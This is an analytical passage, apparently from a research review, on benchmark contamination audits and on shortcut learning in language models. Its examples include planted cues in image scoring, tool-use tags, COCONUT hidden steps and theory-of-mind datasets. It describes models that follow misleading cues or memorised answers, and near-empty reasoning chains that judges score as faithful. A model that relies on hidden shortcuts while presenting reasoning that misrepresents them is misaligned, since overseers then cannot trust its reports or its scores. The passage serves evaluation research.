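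When the researchers replaced the letter with the text of the correct option, the leak raised scores by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 points on versions with a reworded question and the same options. An audit comparing those two versions would not have detected the leak, because the memorised option text appears in both. With the options reworded too, the effect was still about 20 points, averaged over four runs. A training run without the leak gave estimates within two points of zero, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. The original plan ruled out any further ARC study after a failure. The researchers disclose that they broke this rule and argue that the fault in the first attempt was clear from the code.

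A shortcut test can fail in the same way. If training on direct rules seems to have no effect on the puzzle model, the experimenter first has to check that the model learned to use those rules in the format the test grades.

Choosing which questions to analyse after seeing the results can also mislead. On GSM8K, Opoku and Banahene looked at the 25 leaked questions that the first model newly answered correctly in their public wording. Accuracy on the fresh forms of those questions had risen by 40 points. This is not strong evidence that the leak carried over, because accuracy also rose by 25 points on the fresh forms of the 12 unleaked questions that the model newly answered correctly. A question that improved in one wording, whether by luck or for some other reason, is likely to have improved in the others. The remaining 15-point difference was not statistically significant. Difference-in-differences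 avoids the problem because it groups questions by whether the researchers leaked them, not by how the model later did.

A similar problem arises with the letter puzzle if an experimenter keeps only the broken prompts that the untrained model answered correctly and then tests a trained model on them. The untrained model's success rate on these prompts is 100% by construction, so any change must be a fall, and some of that fall would appear even if the training had no effect.

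### Clean models can show a gap

Researchers usually can't choose which questions leak, so they have to audit a finished model by comparing its performance on original and paraphrased questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this approach on existing results for 47 public models and 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions.

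A raw gap between original and paraphrase proves little. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, clean base models already scored about 21 points higher on the originals. This was as large as the gap in models contaminated on purpose. The wrong endings are designed to mislead, and paraphrasing them made the questions harder for every model. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the gap of a clean Llama 2 base model:

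corrected effect = (original − paraphrase) in the tested model − (original − paraphrase) in the clean model

Training on leaked test questions gave an average corrected effect of 18.7 points. Training with only one pass over the questions gave 6.2 points, and fine-tuning on only the legitimate training split gave −1.2 points. Xiao and Cheng report detecting contamination in 62% to 86% of models across the contaminated conditions, but the highest rate in their table is 75%, or six of eight models. Both figures exclude models trained on paraphrased test questions. The audit detected none of those, because they scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions did reveal the contamination, with a gap of 33.4 points.

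The audit flagged neither of the two models trained on the legitimate split. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The result also doesn't show that training on the legitimate split leaves scores unchanged. Such training could raise accuracy equally on originals and paraphrases, and subtracting one accuracy from the other would cancel the gain.

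Xiao and Cheng found that replacing the original questions with paraphrases moved no public model more than three places in the ranking. Giving models equal training on the test task changed the GSM8K ranking much more. One reason for the difference is that paraphrasing removes the benefit of having seen the exact wording but leaves the benefit of practice at the task.

### What a negative audit can rule out

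When no clean base model is available, the auditor can write new questions that no model has seen, reword them in the same way, and measure how much the rewording matters. Opoku and Banahene used this method to audit five public models on GSM8K and ARC, and found no sign of contamination under their rule. But the rule was strict and the sets of new questions were small. In simulations, the rule detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

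Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that an audit can detect 80% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e √m)

Here m is the number of questions tested and e is the difference between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 200 questions, an audit needs about 18% of the benchmark to have leaked if e = 1, and about 35% if e = 0.5. These figures are optimistic for small audits. When the researchers used the formula to choose sample sizes, all nine of their tests fell short of the intended 80%.

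Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH benchmark. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

### Asking for the answer without the working

A more direct check is to give a model the start of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) prompts models with, for example, the first 60% of a question, and also checks whether the continuation contains the right answer. Some models reproduce test questions with even less prompting. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from a programming benchmark and then reproduced the next four in order.

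This works less well if the model trained on a different wording. *The Illusion of Reasoning* gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of GSM8K questions known to be in its training data. In 39.8% of cases, at least one of 16 attempts reached the correct answer. When the researchers reworded the questions, the rate fell to 17.6%.

The paper's own method, the zero-CoT probe ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), doesn't depend on wording. It works as follows:

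1. The tester prevents the model from writing a chain. With an open model, the tester starts the response with "The final answer is" and an opening answer box, so the model has to fill in the answer at once. With a closed model, the tester can only ask for the answer alone.
2. A second model rewrites each question with new numbers of similar size, keeping the same steps. One original question has a stack of books 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch and 6 books, so each book averages 160 pages. The new version has 15 inches, 90 pages to the inch and 5 notebooks, giving 270. Two further models have to agree that the new answer is correct.
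3. The tester compares performance on the two sets, still without a written chain. A model that calculates silently should do about equally well on both. A model that has stored the link between question and answer should do worse on the new numbers.

Qwen2.5-Math had trained on the MATH training set, and it answered 49.3% of those questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 43.1% when the researchers changed only the wording and to 31.3% when they also changed the numbers. The gap between old and new numbers disappears when the model can write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, it scored 95.8% on the original questions and 96.2% on the renumbered versions under that condition.

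The probe turns the statistical significance of the drop into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For a p-value below about 0.37, the formula is

B = 1 / (−e p ln p), C = B / (B + 1)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A p-value of 0.05 gives C ≈ 0.71. This is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that contamination is 71% likely. Nor does the score measure how severe the contamination is, although *The Illusion of Reasoning* presents it that way. In one of the paper's experiments, a drop of about ten points gave a score of 0.578 with 50 questions, 0.794 with 100 and 1.000 with 1,000.

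### Other explanations for the drop

The new numbers might be harder to work with. Dividing 1,350 by 5 differs slightly from dividing 960 by 6, and small differences could matter more when a model can't write anything down. Two of the paper's checks address this only partly. Human raters judged 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but what is equally difficult for people may not be for a model. The equal scores with a written chain are also weak evidence, since accuracy was close to 100% and the extra difficulty might appear only without a chain.

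The best control applies the same renumbering to questions the model hasn't seen. The experiment used GSM1K, a set of problems in the style of GSM8K that appeared after the tested models were trained. Renumbering lowered DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K from 29.7% to 21.7% but raised its score on GSM1K from 16.0% to 18.3%. These changes differ by about 10 points, which harder numbers can't easily explain unless the rewriting treated the two sets differently. The experiment had no equivalent unseen set for MATH, so some of the 18-point drop there could still come from difficulty.

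The researchers also split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, in half and trained a model on reworded versions of one half. The probe gave high scores for that half and scores near 0.5 or 0.6 for the other. In another test, they checked whether a developer could hide contamination by adding renumbered questions to the training data. Accuracy still fell from 39.2% on the originals to 28.6% on the researchers' own renumbered versions.

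These controls make a general penalty for new numbers unlikely, but they don't show exactly what the model has stored. The drop could occur because the model linked the book question directly to 160, or because it learned an intermediate step, such as 12 × 80 = 960, that makes the rest easier to do silently.

If a model still gives the old answer after the question changes, that is a clearer sign that it has stored the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took school mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly without a chain of thought in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each. In English, the models gave the old answer at least once in ten new attempts for 27% to 32% of the problems. These figures overstate recall,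 because about a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculate, and the low rate of old answers supports this. Their other evidence is harder to interpret. When they changed only the wording, the models still solved 70% to 86% of the selected English problems without a chain. But the researchers had selected problems the models had already solved, so some of the fall from 100% would have happened even with the original wording.

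Even if a probe identifies a stored answer perfectly, the model may not normally use that answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* argues that written reasoning masks memorisation. But a model that can write out its reasoning might ignore its stored answer and solve the problem properly, which would also give equal scores on old and new numbers. Removing the written reasoning shows that a shortcut is available, much as a broken prompt in the letter puzzle shows that a model can fall back on the direct rule.

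### What this means for a shortcut in the prompt

Contamination audits can help when a shortcut test uses well-known questions. If a prompt contains a hint and the model answers correctly without a usable chain, it may have remembered the answer instead of using the hint. Renumbering the question can separate these cases. An experimenter could give the model the notebook version with the hint "270". An answer of 160 would point to memory, while 270 would mean that the model used the hint or worked out the answer. The same prompt without the hint would show how often the model can work it out unaided.

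The audits can't show whether training taught a model to use or ignore hints in general. Suppose the puzzle model trains on 1,000 prompts with direct rules, including 100 of the 200 broken prompts in the test, and every sample answer stops at the gap. Its success rate might fall from 70% to 10% on both the 100 broken prompts it has seen and the 100 it hasn't. The difference-in-differences estimate would be (10 − 70) − (10 − 70) = 0. That would correctly indicate no effect from memorising particular puzzles, but it would miss the 60-point fall in both groups.

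Paraphrasing the puzzles or changing their numbers has the same limitation, because the habit would carry over to the altered puzzles. To measure the habit, the experimenter has to vary whether the training data contained the cue, not just which questions it contained.

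## Cues planted in training: image scoring and hidden-state reasoning

Researchers can measure reliance on a shortcut by planting a cue in the training data and controlling how well it predicts the right answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Of Chains and Gains* with models that score image quality. They tested a model before training, a copy trained with a cue that helped predict the answer, and a copy trained with the same cue when it was no longer linked to the answer.

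### Scoring pictures with a cue in the prompt

In image quality assessment, a model writes a chain of thought about a picture and then scores its quality. The correct score is the average rating from human viewers. Li and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a score close enough to that average and another for answering in the right format. Neither reward depends on the content of the chain of thought, so a model can earn the score reward by examining the picture or by using anything else that predicts the rating.

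The researchers measured performance with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the model's scores with the order of the human ratings. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pictures and d is the difference between a picture's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and exactly opposite orders give −1. If a model ranks four pictures correctly except that it swaps the middle two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

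Li and colleagues added one of four kinds of cue to the prompt:

- a letter, A or B
- a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source
- an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence, written once or repeated eight times

The source descriptions and preliminary ratings express an opinion about quality, while the letters and the neutral sentence do not.

For each kind of cue, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text as input. In the correlated copy's training data, the cue matched the rating for about 90% of the pictures, so "4.50" usually came with a highly rated picture and "1.50" with a low-rated one. For the independent copy, they shuffled the cues among the pictures. Both copies trained on the same pictures in the same order, with the same settings. The researchers then tested the models on new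 pictures from the same collection, with the cues aligned with the ratings, shuffled, reversed or removed.

| Cue | Correlated copy, aligned | Correlated copy, reversed | Correlated copy, no cue | Independent copy, aligned | Independent copy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| Source description | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
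| Repeated sentence | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.825 |

### Accuracy that depends on the cue

With aligned cues, every correlated copy did better than its independent control, so a test using only aligned cues would have made the correlated copies look like better judges of pictures. Reversing the source descriptions lowered the correlated copies' correlation from 0.881 to −0.027, and reversing the preliminary ratings lowered it from 0.878 to −0.011. The independent copies stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 however the researchers changed the cues.

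When the cue is reversed, the picture and the cue push the score in opposite directions. Here the two effects roughly cancelled, so the correlation near zero doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture.

Li and colleagues summarise reliance on the cue with an interaction, which works like a difference-in-differences estimate:

I = (ρ correlated, aligned − ρ independent, aligned) − (ρ correlated, reversed − ρ independent, reversed)

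For the preliminary ratings, the interaction I is (0.878 − 0.814) − (−0.011 − 0.817) = 0.892. A real improvement in judging pictures would remain after the cue was reversed, so the interaction would be near zero. It was 0.903 for source descriptions, 0.300 for the repeated sentence and 0.046 for the letters. The effect of the letters is small and comes from one pair of models, but it is probably real. Reversing the letters lowered the correlated copy's result by 0.044, whereas reversing a cue never changed an independent copy's result by more than 0.004.

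The correlated and independent copies had the same practice at scoring and the same extra text in their prompts, so neither the practice nor the text can explain why the copies differ. Reversing the cue rules out the possibility that the correlated copy led because it judged the pictures better.

Tests without a cue measure how well the correlated copies learned to judge the pictures themselves. Copies trained with letters or the repeated sentence did as well as their controls. The others did somewhat worse than their controls, scoring 0.781 against 0.821 after training with source descriptions and 0.760 against 0.820 after training with preliminary ratings. Even these copies had become much better at judging pictures than the starting model, which scored 0.613, but they still followed the cue when it was present.

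These results don't show how the models used their written chains, which Li and colleagues tested separately on models without planted cues. They replaced each picture's chain with one that the same model had written for another picture. The starting model's correlation fell from 0.601 to 0.053, but after reinforcement learning the same swap lowered it only from 0.893 to 0.809. The training pictures don't explain this change, because a copy trained on a different collection of photographs also depended little on the chain. Its correlation fell from 0.739 to 0.674, although the task and prompt were still familiar. A larger trained model, with 32 billion parameters, depended on the chain much more, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.393.

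Replacing the chain with meaningless filler hardly lowered any of these models' results, and the starting model's result rose by 0.050. The starting model therefore didn't need a correct chain, although a wrong one could mislead it badly.

### Models that already follow cues

The correlations mix the effect of the cue with the model's skill at judging pictures. To isolate the cue, Li and colleagues scored each picture with both versions of it and took the average difference. Since the picture stays the same, only the cue can cause a consistent shift. These are the shifts in points on the rating scale:

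| Cue | Starting model | Correlated copy | Independent copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | −0.013 | 0.108 | −0.004 |
| Source description | 0.235 | 1.360 | 0.006 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.820 | 1.372 | 0.007 |
| Repeated sentence | −0.034 | 0.587 | −0.009 |

The starting model already followed the preliminary ratings and, to a lesser extent, the source descriptions, so the estimated effect of correlated training depends on which model is used as the baseline. For the preliminary ratings, the correlated copy's shift is 0.55 points larger than the starting model's and 1.37 points larger than the independent copy's.

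Both figures are correct. The smaller one measures how much more the model followed the cue after training than before, and the larger one compares training on informative ratings with training on uninformative ones. The independent copy saw many uninformative ratings in training, and its shift fell from 0.820 to 0.007, so it is not a neutral baseline. Training the control in the letter puzzle on direct rules that often point to the wrong letter carries the same risk. The comparison doesn't include a copy that practised scoring with no cue in the prompt, which would show how much of the fall came from practice alone.

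Training on informative preliminary ratings increased the shift on the same picture by two thirds. Yet when the ratings were reversed, the correlated copy had a correlation of −0.011, better than the starting model's −0.315. This is probably because the copy also got better at judging pictures, which partly offset the misleading cue. A tester who compared only the correlations could wrongly conclude that training had made the model more resistant to the ratings.

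Text-only language models also often follow cues before assistant training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave six base models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the sentence "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They used only questions that both the base model and its assistant version answered correctly without the cue. With the questions in plain text, the base models switched to the cued option in 25% to 75% of cases. Assistant training significantly lowered this rate in four of the six models.

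Testing in a chat format would have given different results. Chat formats mark which parts of a prompt come from the user and which from the assistant, and base models have little practice with them. In its chat format, the Llama-3.1-8B base model never switched, while the assistant version switched on 47.5% of questions. In plain text, the base model switched on 75.1% and the assistant version on 58.4%. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the chat questions correctly even without a cue, which left few correct answers that a cue could change.

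Training that contains no cues can also change how a model responds to them. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which included a planted cue. They tested it on chat prompts that they had chosen without looking at any model's answers. A cue raised the probability of the cued option by an average of 6 percentage points before the fine-tuning and 47 points afterwards. The increase was also 47 points in a version trained on 939,000 examples.

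Attention heads are small components that move information between parts of the text. In three assistant models, resetting just eight of them to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into an assistant model barely changed how often it followed cues. This suggests that the mechanism already existed in the base model and that assistant training activated it in the chat format.

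In the letter puzzle, the control trained only on chains could therefore become more responsive to direct rules just by learning the format. A model can also become less responsive to both good and bad cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to give the same answer with and without a cue, and correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

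The untrained and trained controls sometimes agree. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. Its training data contained 500 factual questions, which often benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they put a tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question, then tested whether adding the tag to GSM8K mathematics problems would prompt needless searches.

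The tag raised the search rate by 0.1 points in the untrained model, by 1.4 points after training without the tag, and by 39.2 points after training with it. The estimated effect of planting the cue is 39.1 points with the untrained model as the control, or 37.8 points with the model trained without the tag. Accuracy would hardly have revealed this effect, because the model trained with the tag solved 83.0% of the problems when the tag was present and 84.4% when it was absent.

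Yang and colleagues also put the opening line of a Python script on the mathematics problems in training, then tested the line on factual questions. It raised the rate of Python calls by 5.2 points, but it also raised the rate by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 points after training without the cue, so the planted link explains little of the increase. Without these controls, the increase would have looked like a small learned shortcut. They suggest that a model learns a shortcut to a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well, which this model had not done with Python.

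### A shortcut learned while written steps disappear

Other experiments changed both the training data and the way the model reasons. A standard language model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, turns it into a word, and uses that word as part of its next input. COCONUT, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, skips the word and feeds the hidden state straight back in. If h is the hidden state at step t and e is the next input, then

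written step: e(t+1) = embedding of the word chosen from h(t)
hidden step: e(t+1) = h(t)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. COCONUT training begins with fully written reasoning chains. Later stages replace the written steps with hidden ones, starting from the beginning of the chain, until the model writes only the answer.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* used this method to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. For the shortcut, another model wrote a passage of at least 400 words about each answer without revealing that it was the answer. If the answer was a city, for example, the passage might describe the city's history and culture. A model trained on these prompts could learn to answer with the passage's subject without working through the question.

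The researchers trained one model with such passages and one without them. They tested both with a passage about the right answer, with no passage, and with a passage about a wrong answer, much as Li and colleagues tested aligned, absent and reversed cues:

| Training | Passage about the right answer | No passage | Passage about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | Slightly above 60% | Slightly above 60% | Slightly above 60% |
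| With passages | Nearly 100% | 13% | Nearly 0% |

The results for the model trained without passages show that a long passage does not by itself distract a model. The model trained with passages had clearly learned to answer with the passage's subject, and it performed poorly without a passage. Removing the cue hurt it much more than it hurt the correlated copies in the image experiment, which scored at or only slightly below their controls. This may be because every passage in training pointed to the right answer, whereas about 10% of the image cues didn't match the rating.

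The comparison leaves out the untrained Llama model, so it doesn't show whether the 13% reflects skills the model failed to learn or skills it lost. No model was trained with passages on unrelated subjects either, so some of the drop to 13% could have occurred because prompts without a long passage were unfamiliar to the model.

The same researchers planted a shortcut in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by making option C correct in about 75% of the training questions. They kept the correct answers evenly spread across the options in the test. The trained model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. The figure would be 25% if wrong answers fell evenly on the incorrect options. Nothing in the test prompt pointed to C, so this is a learned shortcut.

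### Hidden steps or more training

The researchers attribute the shortcut on HotpotQA to the hidden steps. Their main evidence comes from tests that included a passage about a wrong answer. They measured the share of the model's errors that gave the passage's subject as the answer. This share was 20% after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and nearly 100% from the second epoch onward. In the model trained without passages, it stayed below 10%.

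The first epoch used only written chains, and the second introduced the first hidden step. But by the end of the second epoch, the model had also seen every shortcut twice. Either change could explain the jump. To separate them, the researchers would need a model that trained on the same passages for just as long but kept its written chain:

effect of hidden steps = (100 − 20) − change in the written-chain model

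The hidden steps would account for all 80 points if the written-chain model stayed at 20%, but for only 10 if it also went from 20% to 90%. Without this control, the two cases can't be distinguished. The researchers call their explanation of why COCONUT relies on shortcuts largely speculative.

The timing gives some reason to doubt the hidden-step explanation. The model began to follow the shortcut almost every time in the second epoch, when training had replaced only one step of each chain. The chains had up to six steps, so in those with several, most of the reasoning was still in words.

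In another experiment, the researchers swapped hidden states between MMLU questions, and Llama's accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written steps lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. If the hidden states have so little influence on the answer, the shortcut probably runs directly from the prompt to the answer. But the model in this experiment had not trained on the passages, so its hidden states may have mattered less than those of the HotpotQA model.

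Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, ran a more direct test of training time against hidden steps on a different task. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on ProsQA, where a model has to follow a chain of stated links to decide which of two candidates is correct. The researchers changed one link in each of 405 test questions so that the other candidate became correct. They then measured counterfactual responsiveness:

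CFR = P(new correct answer after the edit | correct answer before the edit)

A model that follows the links should change its answer, while one that uses a shortcut may keep the old one. During the two stages that introduced the second and third hidden steps, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but CFR fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A model trained with written chains for the same total of 50 epochs had a CFR of 72.5% at its best checkpoint, so lengthy training did not by itself make the model unresponsive.

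To check the timing, Jin and colleagues started a new run from the end of the stage with two hidden steps and kept it at that stage for six more epochs. CFR stayed level during these epochs, then fell in the first epoch with a third hidden step, six epochs later than in the standard run. It fell most on questions with three-step chains, which had just lost their last written step, and less on questions with longer chains, which still had written steps. This is good evidence that replacing the written steps caused the drop in this setting.

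Jin and colleagues' ProsQA result doesn't settle the HotpotQA case, because they planted no shortcut and used a much smaller model. The pattern also differed. Their model remained responsive after the first two replacements and became much less so when whole chains were hidden, whereas on HotpotQA, reliance on the passage jumped with the first replacement. If HotpotQA worked like ProsQA, that reliance should have risen later, unless most HotpotQA chains were very short. The second pass through the shortcuts therefore remains a serious explanation.

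When hidden-step training improves a model's accuracy, the hidden states themselves may not be the cause. COCONUT gradually removes written reasoning steps during training and also feeds the model's hidden states back into it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) separated these changes with a control that lost its written steps on the same schedule but received learned placeholders instead of its own hidden states. On ProsQA, the control scored 95.4%, compared with 98.0% for COCONUT and 79.0% for a model that wrote out its reasoning, so gradually removing the written steps was enough for most of the gain on this task. Neither model needed the hidden steps or placeholders during testing, since COCONUT scored 97.8% and the control 95.6% without them.

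On GSM8K, by contrast, removing the hidden steps lowered COCONUT's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Hidden steps can matter when the task needs them, so their small role on ProsQA is not a general property of COCONUT.

The training target for the hidden steps also matters. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared COCONUT with CoLaR, which trains hidden steps to match compressed versions of the written ones. Without its hidden steps, COCONUT kept almost all its accuracy on ProsQA, while CoLaR fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two options. Jin and colleagues likewise trained each hidden step to predict the start of the concept that the missing written step would have reached. CFR ended training at 0.30, compared with 0.10 under standard COCONUT training.

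Together, these results suggest that models take shortcuts on ProsQA because training stops rewarding the intermediate steps. A similar test on HotpotQA would train one model with written chains and passages for all six epochs and hold a COCONUT copy at the written stage for an extra epoch. If the errors that follow the passage jumped to nearly 100% during that extra epoch, before any hidden step appeared, repeated exposure to the shortcut would be enough to explain the original result.

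## Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own distribution: theory of mind and causal reasoning

Li and colleagues planted their cues on purpose, but a benchmark can also contain shortcuts that its makers never intended. A model fine-tuned on such a benchmark may learn the shortcuts and still score well on new questions from the same source. Two studies from 2026 looked for this problem, one in questions about what people believe and the other in questions about cause and effect.

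### Two rules that answer most of a benchmark

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, she will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the marble. Harder versions involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, with second-order questions such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?"

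*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates stories for testing theory of mind. It records what every character has seen, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. It also searches for stories that are hard for current models, and GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one set.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They gave a language model a small, balanced sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose rules that might predict the answers. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions. They flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 points and the result was unlikely to be due to chance, or if simple features, such as the length of an option, were too closely linked to the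 correct answer. Four of the eight failed: ExploreToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and FANToM.

Two rules answer most of the ExploreToM questions:

- If the question asks for a room, give the only room in the story or the most prominent one. This applies to 58% of questions and is right for 98% of those.
- If the question asks for a container, give the last one mentioned. This applies to 42% and is right for 72% of those.

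Together the two rules give the right answer to 0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 ≈ 87% of the questions, and adding a rule for questions about the start of the story raises this to 91%. None of the rules depends on who saw what. The container rule works when a character saw the last move and tends to fail when the character missed it, which is the case theory-of-mind tests are mainly about.

The two shares add up to 100%, so Zhong and colleagues probably left out the questions with yes-or-no answers. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the answer is "yes" for 22% of ExploreToM questions and "no" for 4%. Always answering "yes" would be correct for about 85% of the yes-or-no questions.

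### Accuracy and transfer after training

Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM in three ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. The others used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with or without a written chain. They then tested the models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

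| Training on ExploreToM | Accuracy on ExploreToM | Accuracy on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, written chain | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no chain | 96.1% | 34.0% |

The version with 3 billion parameters followed the same pattern and reached nearly the same accuracy on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues suggest that simple rules don't take much capacity to learn.

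For comparison, models were also trained on OpenToM, a dataset that passed the audit. Reinforcement learning with a written chain of thought raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OpenToM from 46.4% to 89.1%. Its accuracy also rose on two datasets it hadn't trained on, by 2.9 points to 70.4% on ToMATO and by 9 points to 71.0% on ExploreToM.

The comparison with OpenToM doesn't show that shortcuts caused the poor transfer from ExploreToM, because the stories, question types and transfer tests also differed. A better control would be a version of ExploreToM in which the last container is the correct answer no more often than any other.

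The fall on Hi-ToM is also ambiguous because Hi-ToM failed the same audit. A model that learned ExploreToM's rules might do badly on Hi-ToM only because Hi-ToM follows different ones. Training on clean data can also cause a similar fall. After supervised training on OpenToM, accuracy on ToMATO dropped from 67.5% to 56.8%, a larger drop than any of the 7-billion-parameter models showed on Hi-ToM.

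Other studies report conflicting results on how well ExploreToM training transfers. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Its score on Hi-ToM also fell, from 44.4% to 37.1%, and its score on OpenToM barely changed. But when Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on about 80,000 ExploreToM examples, its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 30% to 59%, and it improved slightly on OpenToM. They started from a different model and balanced the number of questions per story type, either of which may have affected the results.

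Patterns in Hi-ToM can lead a trained model to score highest on the benchmark's hardest questions. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on Hi-ToM's first-, second- and third-order questions. It then scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those orders, and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it hadn't trained on. Before this training, it had scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order ones.

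The structure of the stories may explain this. Characters usually leave a room one at a time while the others watch. Unless characters also talk to each other, a nested belief depends only on where the object was when one of the characters named in the question first left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it usually includes someone who left early, and an early location is often correct whichever four it names. A model that learned to answer with an early location would fail on first-order questions. Consistent with this, first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0% when Sarangi and Salam trained a model only on fourth-order questions.

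### Why a nearly empty chain can score as faithful

Zhong and colleagues also had other language models rate the written chains out of 10 for logical consistency (being coherent and free of contradictions), faithfulness (reflecting the story and question without inventing events), and efficiency (being concise and focused).

| Model | Questions | Logical consistency | Faithfulness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
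| Untrained | ExploreToM | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Trained on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Untrained | OpenToM | 4.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Trained on OpenToM | OpenToM | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

The model trained on shortcut-prone data has the best faithfulness score. Zhong and colleagues call this score meaningless, because a model that relies on a shortcut can reach its answer with only a few words, without inventing anything.

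A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge measured two things:

faithfulness = statements the story supports / statements made

coverage = necessary steps included / necessary steps

For a question that takes four steps, one model might write eight statements that include all four steps and two invented events. Its faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75 and its coverage is 4/4 = 1. Another model might use the container rule and write only "The keys are in the jar." Its faithfulness is 1/1 = 1, but its coverage is at most 1/4. The shorter chain scores higher on faithfulness because it has fewer statements that could be wrong.

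Lu and colleagues give a more extreme example from models they trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave an answer, so its written reasoning contained no claims about the story that could be false. Training a model three times as large shortened its responses by 88.4% and raised its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 40.7% to 79.2%.

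The consistency score of 1.0 is also hard to interpret. A one-line chain can hardly contradict itself, so it should have scored well by the stated definition. The judges probably marked these chains down for not supporting their answers. If so, the low score indicates missing rather than contradictory reasoning.

A different definition of faithfulness could reverse the result. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) requires a faithful chain to contain all the relevant information and support the answer, so an apparent lucky guess scores zero. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about images, some chains restated the question and then asserted the right answer. They scored low on faithfulness because the judge looked for the objects and relations that led to the answer.

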